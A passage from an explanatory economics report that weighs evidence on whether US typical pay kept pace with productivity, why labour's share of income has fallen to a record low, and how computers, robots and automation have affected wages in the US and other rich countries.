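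EPI's 2015 chart used output prices for productivity and consumer prices for pay, which was a real flaw. EPI has since fixed it by applying one consumer index to both, and has also replaced the older consumer index with the chained one. For 1979–2019, typical pay growth rises from about 14% in EPI's earlier series to about 24% in the current one, although ordinary data revisions may account for some of that. Productivity growth also rises, from 60% to 69%, so the gap between the two changes little.

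Baker says that adjusting pay and productivity with the same price index "barely changes the story". That is right for this century, since EPI's decomposition attributes only 8% of the gap between productivity and median pay in 2000–2019 to differences in price indices. But Baker understates the effect in earlier years, since the share was 19% for 1979–2019 as a whole and nearly half for 1995–2000.

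Still, the typical worker's pay lagged productivity whichever price index is used. EPI's 2015 paper put growth in average compensation between 1973 and 2014 at 42.5% with consumer prices and 63.3% with output prices. Applying the same correction to the median worker's compensation would raise its growth from 9% to about 25%, against 72% for productivity. On living standards, Strain cites Bruce Sacerdote's estimate that the wages of production and nonsupervisory workers, adjusted with the PCE index, rose 24% between 1975 and 2015, or about half a percent a year. Strain says this is better than the "no wage growth" of popular accounts, but he does not call it strong.

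### Typical workers or all workers?

Sherk's report is useful because it shows each step from EPI's conclusion to the opposite one. The figures cover nonfarm business from 1973 to 2014.

| Whose pay, and which prices | Pay growth | Productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production and nonsupervisory workers, older consumer index | 10% | 91% |
| All employees, including bonuses and stock options | 47% | 91% |
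| The same, with the PCE consumer index | 62% | 91% |
| The same, with output prices | 78% | 91% |
| The same, leaving the self-employed out of productivity | 78% | 81% |

The first step is the largest, accounting for 45% of the original gap. It replaces the typical worker's pay with the average for all employees, including executives, rather than correcting the typical worker's figure. Just under three-fifths of the step comes from adding workers who had been left out. The rest comes from counting performance pay, which Sherk says has grown most among top earners.

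Sherk also distrusts EPI's group, production and nonsupervisory workers, because employers seem to leave most of their salaried staff out of it. EPI has a good answer, which is that median compensation grew about as much between 1973 and 2014 (8.7%) as the compensation of production and nonsupervisory workers (9.2%). EPI estimates the median from a separate survey of households, which is unlikely to have the same classification error.

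In EPI's own figures, the gap between productivity and pay depends largely on whose pay is counted. Between 1979 and 2019, productivity rose 59.7%, average compensation 48.4% and median compensation 15.8%. These figures include benefits and use the same measure of consumer prices throughout. Using average instead of median compensation therefore removes about three-quarters of the gap. The remaining 11 points reflect a fall in labour's share of income.

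Lawrence found that average pay kept pace with productivity until about the Great Recession. Baker replied in a post for CEPR (2015) that progressive economists had been saying so for years. In his view, wages stagnated mostly because income shifted from workers such as factory workers and retail clerks to others such as doctors, bankers and chief executives. If so, the claim that "the bosses took it" is true of chief executives but much less true of shareholders, at least before 2000. EPI's decomposition attributes 62% of the gap between productivity and pay in 1979–2019 to unequal pay and 19% to labour's falling share of income, but in 2000–2019 the two contribute about equally.

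The two sides are answering different questions. Feldstein and Sherk ask whether employers, taken together, pay for what their workforce produces. Average compensation and output prices are appropriate for that question, and by those measures employers roughly did so from 1970 to 2000. EPI asks whether an ordinary worker's purchasing power has grown as fast as the economy's capacity to produce. That calls for typical pay and consumer prices, and by those measures it clearly has not. Feldstein and Sherk both say that consumer prices are the right choice for measuring living standards, which are usually what people have in mind when they complain that automation left workers behind.

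Even so, slow growth in median pay does not prove that employers underpay the median worker. Strain suggests that high earners' productivity may have grown faster than everyone else's, which would have made their pay grow faster too. Rognlie similarly points out that EPI's chart compares the pay of middle earners with the productivity of all workers, and that there is little evidence that middle earners' productivity rose as fast as the average. He sees the chart as a clever rebranding of ordinary wage inequality, which he does consider a serious problem.

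EPI responds that even low-paid Americans have become better educated and more experienced, which should have made them more productive. That is plausible, but it does not show that their productivity grew as fast as the average. Baker replies that productivity does not belong to individual workers at all, because the value of what they produce depends on rules. His favourite example is Bill Gates, who would probably not have become rich if anyone could legally copy Microsoft's software. On this view, a rise in a software executive's measured productivity reflects copyright law as much as talent.

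Wage data probably can't settle whether pay has kept up with productivity. In most jobs nobody records how much each employee adds to output, and economists often infer it from pay. It is therefore circular to argue that high earners must have become more productive because their pay rose, or that the median worker must have been underpaid because her pay did not rise.

### Who gained

Wages at different percentiles show which workers received the growth. A worker at the 10th percentile earns more than 10% of workers. The wage figures below come from EPI's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled* and exclude benefits.

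| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hourly wage growth, 1979–2019 | 11.8% | 21.9% | 52.8% |
| Real hourly wage growth, 2019–2025 | 15.0% | 6.6% | 7.4% |
| Real hourly wage growth, 1979–2025 | 28.6% | 30.0% | 64.1% |
| Hourly wage in 2025 | $14.56 | $25.67 | $64.52 |

Low-paid workers' real hourly wage fell by about 16% between 1979 and 1985 and did not stay above its 1979 level until 2015. It is therefore correct that low-wage Americans went a generation without a rise. Gains were far larger at the very top, where Social Security records show that the annual earnings of the best-paid 1% rose 182% between 1979 and 2023. The comparison is loose because one figure measures hourly wages and the other annual earnings.

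The pattern reversed after 2019. The lowest-paid workers gained more in six years than in the previous forty, and twice as much in percentage terms as workers at the 90th percentile. Arindrajit Dube, who had earlier documented this compression of wages with David Autor and Annie McGrew, found that it persists after adjusting for changes in the age, education and sex of the workforce. The adjustment matters because the pandemic could have created a false impression of compression by removing low-paid people from the figures. EPI attributes the gains to a fast recovery in which employers rushed to rehire, and the pattern of pay across industries fits that account. In the Hamilton Project's figures, which run to the third quarter of 2024, leisure and hospitality, the lowest-paid sector, was the only one where pay consistently beat inflation on every measure used. Pay growth was weakest in the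 information sector, which includes much of the software industry.

In 2025, wages at the 10th percentile fell 0.3% after inflation, while the median rose 0.8% and the 90th percentile 0.4%. Wages at the 10th percentile had grown 2.4% a year over the previous five years, so the fall reversed very little of the earlier gain. Average monthly job growth fell from 168,000 to 49,000 and unemployment rose from 4.0% to 4.3%. EPI attributes the weaker labour market to tariffs, deportations and federal layoffs. The tracker's index of typical workers' pay did not change between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, while productivity rose 0.4%.

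People who feel that their pay has not kept up with prices may be right, even about years when the usual statistics improved. The Hamilton Project compared four measures of pay since the end of 2019. All four had risen by late 2024 when adjusted with the PCE index, but one had fallen when adjusted with the consumer price index. The consumer price index better reflects what people pay out of their own pockets, because the PCE index also covers costs that households do not pay directly.

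### Britain, Canada and other rich countries

Computers spread through other rich countries at about the same time, but the distance between productivity and typical pay did not grow equally everywhere.

In Britain, employees' mean compensation grew at almost exactly the same rate as productivity between 1981 and 2019, according to *Have Productivity and Pay Decoupled in the UK?* (Teichgräber and Van Reenen, 2021). The median wage grew more slowly, rising 62% while productivity rose 87%. Rising inequality between employees accounted for about 14 points of that 25-point difference and non-wage benefits for about 8, while differences between price indices explained very little.

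Total compensation, usually the preferred measure of pay, can overstate what workers gain. A substantial part of the increase in British employees' benefits was money that firms paid in to cover old pension commitments. National accounts count this as pay, although it does nothing for a young employee whose own pension is less generous. The averages also leave out the self-employed, who made up nearly 16% of British workers in 2019. Their real income grew 50% over the period, compared with 80% for employees, largely because more of them worked alone and their hours fell.

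Britain's worst period for pay came when productivity stopped growing. Productivity grew 2.34% a year before the financial crisis that began in 2007 and 0.21% a year afterwards. Between 2007 and 2013 the median wage fell by almost 1% a year, and there was no productivity gain in those years that employers could have withheld.

Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers (2021) found that productivity and average pay had both grown much faster in the United States than in Canada since 1976. Median compensation grew at about the same rate in both countries, because the gap between mean and median pay widened much more in the United States. They warn that their estimates of hours worked in Canada are shaky. If those estimates are roughly right, the median American worker gained no advantage over the median Canadian from faster US productivity growth.

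Similar gaps have opened in many other rich countries. Teichgräber and Van Reenen cite work describing this by the OECD, an intergovernmental group of mostly rich countries, and a study by Nolan, Roser and Thewissen that compared productivity with median household income instead of wages. That study found a gap in most of the countries it covered, and a particularly large one in the United States.

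## Why is a smaller share of income going to workers?

American workers now receive the smallest share of business income since records began in 1947. Most of the fall came between 2000 and the early 2010s, long before generative AI, and economists disagree about its cause and its true size.

The usual measure of the labour share divides compensation by the value of output in the nonfarm business sector. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026. The better-known figure of 52.8%, for the second quarter, comes from the Bureau's *Second Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026) and is out of date. The Bureau incorporated annual revisions to the national accounts in November, and its cost and price indices now imply about 53.4% for that quarter. The third quarter is therefore the record low, at least until the next revision on 8 December.

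| Date | Labour share of nonfarm business output |
|---|---|
| Late 1960 (the peak) | 66.2% |
| Early 2000 | 63.9% |
| Most quarters since 2010 | 54–57% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | about 53.9% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% |

The 1960 figure and the range since 2010 come from *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). The 2000 figure comes from Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. The 2025 figure follows from the Bureau's indices.

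One percentage point of workers' share of income is about $250 billion a year. With the share at 53%, that is 1.9% of average compensation, or about $1,500 for someone whose pay and benefits come to $80,000. If the share were still 63.9%, average compensation would be about 21% higher for the same output, though output might have been different.

Pay can rise even as workers' share of income falls. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, average hourly compensation still grew 1.0% after inflation.

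### Why the Commerce Department's figure is lower

Commerce Department data show that employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 in which less than half of the economy's income goes to workers.

The two figures differ mainly in how they treat the self-employed and which parts of the economy they cover. A self-employed plumber, for example, might earn $60,000 a year. The Commerce Department's figure includes all of that in national income but none of it in employee compensation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that she earns the same hourly pay as employees in her sector. If they average $25 an hour and she works 2,000 hours, $50,000 counts as labour income and the other $10,000 as income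 from capital.

The Commerce figure also covers housing, including the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. Housing lowers the workers' share because it generates a lot of income and employs few people, while government raises it because its measured output is mostly pay. The Bureau's figure leaves out government and owner-occupied housing.

### How much of the fall is real?

The largest dispute is over software and research. Until 1999, US statisticians counted a company's spending on software as a running cost, like electricity. That year they reclassified it as investment, and in 2013 they did the same for research and development and for artistic originals such as films. They revised the earlier figures to match.

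Suppose an economy produces consumer goods worth $100. Workers receive $65 and owners receive $35. Of the workers' $65, $5 goes to programmers who write software that firms use in production.

1. Under the old rules, software is an ingredient of the consumer goods. Output is $100 and the labour share is 65%.
2. Under the new rules, software is also a product in its own right, so output is $105.
3. Total income must equal output, so somebody must receive the extra $5. Wages are still $65, so the statisticians add the $5 to the income of the software's owners.
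4. The labour share is now $65 divided by $105, or 61.9%.

Counting software spending as output lowers workers' measured share of income without changing anyone's pay. If that spending were constant, the share would be lower in every year but the trend would stay flat. If it grows from $1 to $5 while workers still receive $65 for every $100 of consumer goods, their measured share falls from 64.4% to 61.9%.

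*Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng, 2020) recalculates workers' share of US income with intellectual property products treated as running costs instead of investment, and finds that the long-run decline disappears. Counting these products as investment adds to measured income, and the paper also questions the assumption that all of this extra income belongs to capital.

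But the new rules are defensible, because a firm that pays programmers to create a booking system owns something that will earn money for years, just as it would if it paid builders to build a warehouse. On this view, the fall is real and reflects the growing value of software and patents, which mostly belong to firms. The study doesn't rule out technology as the cause. If anything, it suggests that technology matters, because the decline comes from growth in the kind of capital that computers made useful.

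The 47% of output that does not go to labour includes depreciation, production taxes, interest and rent as well as profit (Nordqvist, 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*). Software needs replacing much sooner than buildings do. As firms shift towards software, more of their gross income goes to replacing assets, so the gross labour share falls by more than the net share, which is measured after subtracting depreciation.

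Another part of the decline may come from workers who have become owners for tax purposes. A doctor who owns her practice, for example, can take part of her earnings as profit instead of salary. Bernstein (2026), in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, cites research by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that attributes about a third of the corporate sector's decline since 2000 to this relabelling. Most of it occurred in professional services, finance and health care. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, attributed about a third of the fall in the Bureau's measure to the way the Bureau estimates the income of the self-employed. These estimates cover different measures and periods, so they can't be added together.

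Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, rightly objects that wages and salaries are only one component of the income people receive. But most people receive little of the rest. In the speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) notes that the bottom half of US households own less than 3% of wealth and the top tenth own 59%.

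### The competing causes

*The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) argues that firms replaced workers with computers and other equipment as these became cheaper. It attributes about half of the global decline in workers' share of income to this change.

Whether cheaper machines lower the labour share depends on how readily firms substitute them for people. If machines became 10% cheaper relative to labour, Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimates imply that firms would use about 12.5% more machines per worker, so spending on machines would rise relative to wages. But Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, estimate that US manufacturers would use only 5% to 7% more, so their spending on machines would fall relative to wages and the labour share would rise. Many other studies also find a weak response, which makes cheaper machines a doubtful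 explanation for the fall in the labour share.

**Superstar firms.** The labour share can fall even if every firm keeps paying workers the same share of its output. Suppose one firm pays workers 70% of the value of its output and another pays 40%. If the firms are the same size, the overall share is 55%. If the second grows to 60% of their combined output, the overall share falls to 52%.

*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) used US census records for 1982–2012 and found that workers' share of income, the labour share, fell most in industries where sales became most concentrated. The main reason was that firms with low labour shares grew, while the typical firm's labour share changed little. This is good evidence of how the fall happened but weaker evidence of why, because a company can dominate its market by being more productive,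 having better software or buying its rivals.

**Market power.** *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimated that US firms' average mark-up over marginal cost rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. Critics say the method omits much of firms' spending on management, marketing and software, and that including it makes the rise far smaller.

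In *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, Barkai (2020) estimated what firms needed to pay for their capital. He found that wages and capital costs had both fallen as shares of output, while profits above those costs had risen. This does not fit well with a simple automation explanation, in which spending on machines should have replaced spending on workers. The result depends on the assumed cost of capital and on whether the accounts capture all the capital firms use.

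One explanation is that workers have lost bargaining power. In *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, Stansbury and Summers (2020) estimated how much extra workers earned because they belonged to a union or worked for a large firm or in a high-paying industry. This extra pay fell from about 12% of the net output of nonfinancial corporations in the early 1980s to about 6% in the 2010s, a fall large enough to account for the whole decline in the labour share. Some of the extra pay may not have come from bargaining power, since large firms may employ people with skills that surveys do not record.

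Elsby and colleagues found that workers' share of income fell more in industries that were more exposed to imports. They calculated that imports could explain 3.3 percentage points of a 3.9-point decline in employees' share over 25 years. The timing of the decline fits the surge in Chinese imports after 2000. But Autor and colleagues found that workers' share also fell in retail and wholesale trade, where foreign competitors can't easily replace American workers.

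**Automation.** In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) distinguish between technology displacing workers from existing tasks and creating new tasks for them. They estimate that from 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced US labour demand by 0.48% a year, but new tasks nearly offset this by raising it 0.47% a year. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced demand by 0.70% a year, while new tasks raised it by only 0.35%.

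These estimates are partly circular as evidence on the labour share, because Acemoglu and Restrepo infer displacement from falls in industries' labour shares that prices and substitution do not explain. An increase in market power could also cause such falls. Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, offer a more independent test. Across 18 rich countries, they found that industries with faster productivity growth tended to have falling labour shares, especially from the 1980s, although total employment did not fall as a result.

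If they were all correct, the estimates for just software accounting, cheaper machines, bargaining and trade would together explain more than three times the actual decline in workers' share of income. Grossman and Oberfield (2022) make the same criticism of this literature in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*. The estimates add up to too much partly because the causes overlap. Software helps large firms grow, large firms can bargain harder, and the threat of moving production abroad weakens unions. Automation probably contributed, but nobody has shown that it caused most of the decline.

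### Countries where the share did not fall

Other countries bought the same computers, so comparing them helps check whether computers reduced workers' share of income. Karabarbounis and Neiman found that the share fell in 42 of the 59 countries for which they had long enough records. *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2024) reports that the decline has continued in the United States and elsewhere.

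In *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-housing) Labor Share*, Gutiérrez and Piton (2020) dispute that labor's share of income has fallen globally. They point out that corporate accounts in many European countries include a lot of housing, while American ones include little. After removing housing and adjusting for self-employment, they found a roughly stable labor share in most advanced economies, with the United States as the main exception. Britain is consistent with this finding, since average compensation there kept up with productivity between 1981 and 2019.

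If they are right, technology alone cannot explain the American decline, but it could in combination with something more specific to the United States, such as weaker unions or less competition. The same software may raise profits instead of wages where employers can set pay with little resistance.

### Did AI cause the record low?

The labour share falls when hourly compensation grows more slowly than productivity and output prices combined. The Bureau's November figures show which of these changed.

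| Nonfarm business, growth over the year | To third quarter 2025 | To third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly compensation | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Productivity | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Output prices | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| Labour share (in percent, not points) | −1.2% | −1.7% |

Workers' share of income fell faster in the second year, even though productivity growth slowed and pay growth picked up slightly. The faster fall was due to prices, which rose especially fast in the second quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of 7.0%. Roytburg attributes that spring and summer's inflation to oil. Profits rose by $400.9 billion in the second quarter, after rising by $74.4 billion in the first, according to Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates from before the September revisions.

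The fall in workers' share of income looks more like prices outpacing pay than machines replacing workers. Hours worked rose 0.2% over the year, and Barr said in July that there was little evidence so far that AI was displacing workers across the economy. Feldstein found that compensation takes about two years to catch up with productivity gains. If a similar lag applies here, some of the fall may reverse. AI could still have contributed if workers who feared being replaced accepted smaller pay rises.

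Tariffs probably also lowered labour's measured share. The Bureau's measure of output includes taxes on production and imports, which go to neither workers nor owners. If workers receive $54 of every $100 of output and customs duties add another $1, the labour share falls to 53.5% with no change in pay or profit. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, corrected for the surge in duties and concluded that labour's share had not declined since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He wrote before the latest two quarters of data, so his conclusion may no longer hold.

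The longer record also gives reason to doubt that AI is the cause. The share had already fallen into the 54–57% range by the 2010s, and Phillips quotes the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli as saying that the return on corporate capital was higher in the years after the pandemic than in the years before it. In June, economists at the New York Fed (2026) found that the decline after the pandemic resembled earlier ones in its relation to the business cycle and in the role of shifts in activity between industries. One of them, Richard Audoly, told S&P Global (2026) that the share seemed to be falling across all industries. AI adoption varies widely between industries, so it does not easily explain such a broad fall.

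Gregory Daco, an economist at EY-Parthenon, says the recent productivity gains began before the AI boom and credits them to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and cautious hiring after the pandemic. But he thinks AI has concentrated gains in fewer firms.

That concentration is the most plausible way AI has already lowered the labour share. A chip designer with large profits and few employees reduces the national labour share as it grows, even if its chips never replace any workers. Baker (2026) reports in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* that between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, profits rose 303% in computers and electronics and 270% in the information industry, while the economy grew 53.5% in cash terms. But profits also rose 292% in chemicals, which includes drugs, and 590% in fossil fuels, so AI can't be the only reason profits outgrew the economy.

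The accounting rules for software add to the decline in workers' measured share of income. When an AI company pays researchers to develop a model, statisticians count the cost as investment and credit the matching income to capital. A boom in AI research therefore lowers that share even as the researchers' salaries rise.

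## Did computers, software and robots hold wages down?

Automation has probably held down the pay of some American workers, especially people without degrees who did routine work in factories and offices. The evidence that it lowered pay on average is much weaker. Economic theory allows average pay to rise or fall, because a machine that replaces workers also makes the economy more productive, and either effect can be larger.

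### How a machine can raise output and lower pay

Much of the recent research uses the model behind Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of displacement and new tasks. It treats production as a long list of tasks. Firms give each task to workers or to machines, whichever costs less. When a machine becomes able to do a worker's task more cheaply, pay comes under two opposite pressures:

1. Workers lose the task and have to compete for the ones that remain. This is the displacement effect, and it lowers the labour share.
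2. The task costs less, so the economy can produce more with the same people. This is the productivity effect, and it raises demand for workers in the remaining tasks.

Average pay falls if the labour share shrinks by a larger percentage than output per hour grows. How far the labour share shrinks depends on how much work machines take over, while the growth in output per hour depends on how much cheaper the machines are than the workers they replace. The machines most likely to lower average pay are therefore those only just cheap enough to replace people. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these "so-so" technologies and give automated customer service as an example.

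Suppose an economy consists of 100 tasks, and buyers always spend the same amount on each. Workers do 60 of the tasks and receive 60% of income, while machines do the other 40. An invention then lets machines take over one of the workers' tasks. The workers it displaces find jobs in the remaining 59, at whatever wage employers will pay.

| | Machine does the task 10% more cheaply | Machine does the task 90% more cheaply |
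|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 60% → 59% | 60% → 59% |
| Output, with the existing stock of machines | +0.1% | +2.3% |
| Average pay, with the existing stock of machines | −1.6% | +0.6% |
| Average pay, after firms have built more machines | +0.2% | +4.0% |

With the labour share down to 59%, output has to rise 1.7% to keep pay where it was. Until firms can add to their stock of machines, an invention has to cut the cost of the task by more than 80% to raise output that much.

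Pay does better in the long run because machines stop being scarce. At first, the machines' owners earn more because there is more for the same machines to do. If manufacturers can keep making machines at the same cost, competition pushes the owners' return back to its old level, and workers get the saving from automation. Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot Arithmetic*, showed that average wages will rise in the long run under fairly general conditions, as long as markets are competitive and equipment gets cheaper relative to consumer goods. The argument fails if a dominant firm can keep the saving as profit.

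Average pay can also rise while some workers lose permanently. Suppose clerks do 20 of the workers' 60 tasks and cannot do anybody else's job. If the machine with the 10% saving takes over one of their tasks, clerks earn about 3% less and everybody else earns about 2% more, even after firms have built all the machines they want.

New tasks that people do better than machines have the opposite effect, raising both the demand for labour and the labour share. Whether technology as a whole helps workers therefore depends partly on the empirical question of whether new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones.

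### Does pay rise faster when productivity does?

Stansbury and Summers tested the link between productivity and pay with regressions of roughly this form:

*growth in pay = a + b × growth in productivity + an allowance for unemployment*

*b* measures pass-through, meaning how many points of extra pay growth go with an extra point of productivity growth. The constant *a* captures anything that steadily raises or lowers pay growth regardless of productivity. The equation uses growth averaged over three years because employers may take time to notice a productivity gain and adjust pay.

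Stansbury and Summers's main estimate of *b* for median compensation between 1975 and 2015 was 0.73, but it fell to 0.33 when they allowed pay to respond only in the same year. Their main estimate for production and nonsupervisory workers was 0.53. The gap between the two main estimates is odd because median pay and the pay of production and nonsupervisory workers grew by about the same amount over the period, and Stansbury and Summers could not fully explain it.

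Slow productivity growth may have cost ordinary workers a lot of pay. Stansbury and Summers calculated that median pay in 2016 would have been about 41% higher if productivity had kept growing at its 1949–1973 rate. It would have been about 33% higher if mean pay had not grown faster than median pay after 1973, and 4–8% higher if the labour share had not fallen.

In its reply, *New paper on pay-productivity link does not overturn EPI findings*, EPI accepted that productivity growth may have been pushing pay up, "all else equal", but said that all else was not equal. Unemployment averaged about 1.8 percentage points more in 1975–2014 than in 1950–1973, and high unemployment goes with slow pay growth. In EPI's version of the regression, the constant *a*, which is the growth in typical pay not explained by productivity or unemployment, also fell from 2.5% a year in the earlier period to almost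 zero in the later one.

EPI also disputed the estimate of *b* for production and nonsupervisory workers, which an early version of the study had put at 0.6. EPI got 0.5 after controlling for the level of unemployment as well as changes in it, and a statistically insignificant 0.3 after leaving out the late 1990s.

Leaving out the late 1990s is a harsh test, because that was the only long productivity boom in the period and a regression needs variation. But the result shows how much the estimate depends on that one episode. The 41 observations overlap, so they contain only about 14 separate three-year periods. Unemployment was also unusually low in the most informative of those. EPI did not report the same test for median pay, where the link was stronger.

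The later comparison with Canada gives some support to Stansbury and Summers. Greenspon and colleagues extended the test to 1961–2019. According to their VoxEU column, *b* was close to 1 in the United States for average pay, median pay and the pay of production and nonsupervisory workers. In Canada, *b* was only about a half for average pay, and the estimates for recent decades were so imprecise that there may have been no link. They also found no link for median pay in Canada, though their data on it are poor.

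These estimates are not very stable. In 2017, using different data and a shorter period, Stansbury and Summers estimated the Canadian figure for average pay at 0.95. They also found much weaker links in France, Italy, Japan and reunified Germany than in Britain or the United States.

Greenspon and colleagues suggest that the link between productivity and pay is weak in Canada because the economy is small and open, so foreign markets help determine both. They also found a weak link in US regions of about Canada's size. If they are right, workers in a place that becomes more productive may get little of the gain. Some of it would reach people elsewhere, for example through lower prices.

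### Did technology widen the gap?

A positive *b* does not show what pulled pay down. Stansbury and Summers tested for the effect of technology, and their clearest result was that the gap between mean and median pay did not widen any faster when productivity grew faster. During the boom of 1996–2003, productivity grew 2.3% a year and the ratio of mean to median pay rose 0.4% a year. From 2003 to 2014, productivity growth slowed to 1.2% a year, but the ratio rose faster, at 0.9% a year.

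The evidence on the labour share is less clear. Over the full period since the 1970s, faster productivity growth was not associated with a significantly faster fall in the labour share. Since 2000, each extra percentage point of productivity growth has been associated with a fall of 0.43% a year. That figure shrinks to 0.07% when the data are averaged over five years, which suggests that much of it reflects pay taking a few years to catch up with productivity. Stansbury and Summers also found no sign that the labour share fell faster when equipment prices did, which would be expected if cheaper machines were the cause.

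The economist Brad DeLong thought the evidence was good but the conclusion too reassuring. In *Should-Read*, DeLong (2018) said he would answer "not yet" rather than "no". He agreed that past productivity growth had little connection with rising inequality. To the extent that technology and education were behind the rise, he thought the main problem was that Americans' educational progress had slowed. But he warned that the past might be a poor guide to newer technology.

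In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States. For each group, they estimated how much of its work had consisted of routine tasks in industries that went on to automate heavily. Wages grew much more slowly in the groups that lost the most tasks to automation. Differences in task loss accounted for 50–70% of the changes in relative pay between groups from 1980 to 2016, and the pattern held when they allowed for union decline and rising market power.

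The two findings could both be true. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the automation they studied brought only modest productivity gains. In the economy of 100 tasks, the machine that takes over a clerk's task adds about 0.1% to output at first but opens a 5% pay gap between clerks and everybody else. A technology like that could greatly change relative pay without raising productivity enough for Stansbury and Summers's test to detect.

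The effect of steady automation would be just as hard to detect. If machines took over about the same amount of routine work every year, however fast productivity grew, any harm to pay would be included in the constant *a*. Stansbury and Summers describe what the constant captures as "other factors", and they favour institutional explanations such as weaker unions. Their regressions can't separate institutional causes from slow, continuous displacement of workers.

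The 2022 study compares groups with one another, so it would miss a gain that reached everybody, and Acemoglu and Restrepo need a model to draw any conclusion about the level of pay. The study also infers automation partly from falling labour shares, as their earlier estimates did, so its measure of automation may include the effects of market power. The people who did routine factory work were also the most exposed to Chinese imports and the decline of unions in the same decades. Statistical controls help to separate these effects from those of automation but are unlikely to do so completely.

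Judging by the two studies together, automation probably changed who earns what, but bursts of technical progress are unlikely to explain why typical pay fell behind productivity.

### Computers, pencils and broadband

Researchers can get closer to cause and effect by looking at the people who received a technology. Krueger (1993), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, used US surveys from 1984 and 1989 and found that people who used a computer at work earned 10–15% more than similar people who did not. This difference alone does not show that using computers raised their pay.

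DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, found a similar premium in Germany. But in the German surveys, workers who used pencils, calculators or telephones also earned substantially more, as did those who worked sitting down. Giving a labourer a pencil would not raise his wage by a tenth. Employers had probably given computers, like pencils and desks, to people they already paid well for other reasons.

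Norway provided a better test because limited public funding meant broadband reached some municipalities years before others. Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015), in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, compared workers as broadband arrived. Skilled workers' wages rose by about 0.2% for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of households that could get broadband, while unskilled workers' prospects got worse. Broadband helped people who did abstract, non-routine work and replaced some of the routine work that others did. These effects are much smaller than Krueger's premium, and they fit the task model well.

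### Robots

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) studied industrial robots in 722 US local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. A simple comparison of these areas could mislead, because American firms might have bought robots in response to local business conditions. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each area's exposure to robots from its earlier mix of industries and how fast the same industries had adopted robots in Europe.

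One more robot per thousand workers lowered wages in an area by about 0.8% relative to other areas. After allowing for trade between areas, which spreads the benefit of cheaper goods, the estimated national effect was a fall of about 0.4% in wages and 0.2 percentage points in the share of people in work. The United States added roughly one robot per thousand workers over the period studied, so robots lowered average wages by about 0.4% in total. The loss was much larger in car-making towns, but the national figure is far smaller than the 45% by which typical pay would have to rise to catch up with productivity since 1979.

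Germany has far more robots per worker, but the losses there were harder to find. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* that robots reduced manufacturing employment but that new service jobs made up for it. Many factory workers stayed with their employer and took on different tasks, and young people chose other careers. German works councils and unions may have made it easier to move people than to dismiss them. If so, the same robot can affect workers differently in different countries, as the comparisons of labour shares also suggested.

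### What happens to the people whose firm automates?

Local averages can hide large losses for individuals. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) used tax and benefit records to follow Dutch workers, and found that those who had been with a firm for at least three years lost a total of 9% of one year's earnings over the five years after it automated.

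The 2020 draft uses data on 35,567 Dutch firms from 2000 to 2016. The firms reported what they spent on outside automation services, which cover anything from warehouse systems to self-service checkouts. Most spent little in a typical year and then a lot at once, so Bessen and colleagues counted a firm as automating when this spending, relative to its other costs, reached at least three times its usual level. About 29% of firms did so at least once. The researchers compared workers at these firms with workers on similar pay in the same industry whose firms automated later. This avoids comparing growing firms that automate with struggling firms that never do.

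In the draft's estimates, which put the total loss slightly higher at 10%, the damage built up gradually:

- Annual earnings were 1% lower in the year of automation and 3% lower four years later. The total came to about €4,000 per worker.
- In the fifth year, 12.5% of the remaining workers left automating firms, compared with 8.8% in the comparison group.
- Workers spent about 13 extra days without a job over the five years.
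- Benefits replaced only about 15% of the lost earnings, and early retirement became more common.

Daily pay hardly changed for people in work, so most of the loss must have fallen on the minority who left and spent time without a job. Their losses would have been far larger than the 9% average. Recent hires lost nothing, perhaps because firms had chosen them with the new system in mind.

The results hold up when Bessen and colleagues exclude firms that merged, split or restructured at about the same time. The effects shrink somewhat when they exclude firms that seem to have changed managers, so new managers may account for part of the effects.

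The same researchers found no comparable loss of earnings when firms' spending on computers suddenly jumped. This is evidence against treating all office technology as a threat to jobs, though the figures cover hardware and not software. One plausible reason for the difference is that a computer usually helps the worker using it, while an automated warehouse does the picker's job.

### Firms that automate often grow

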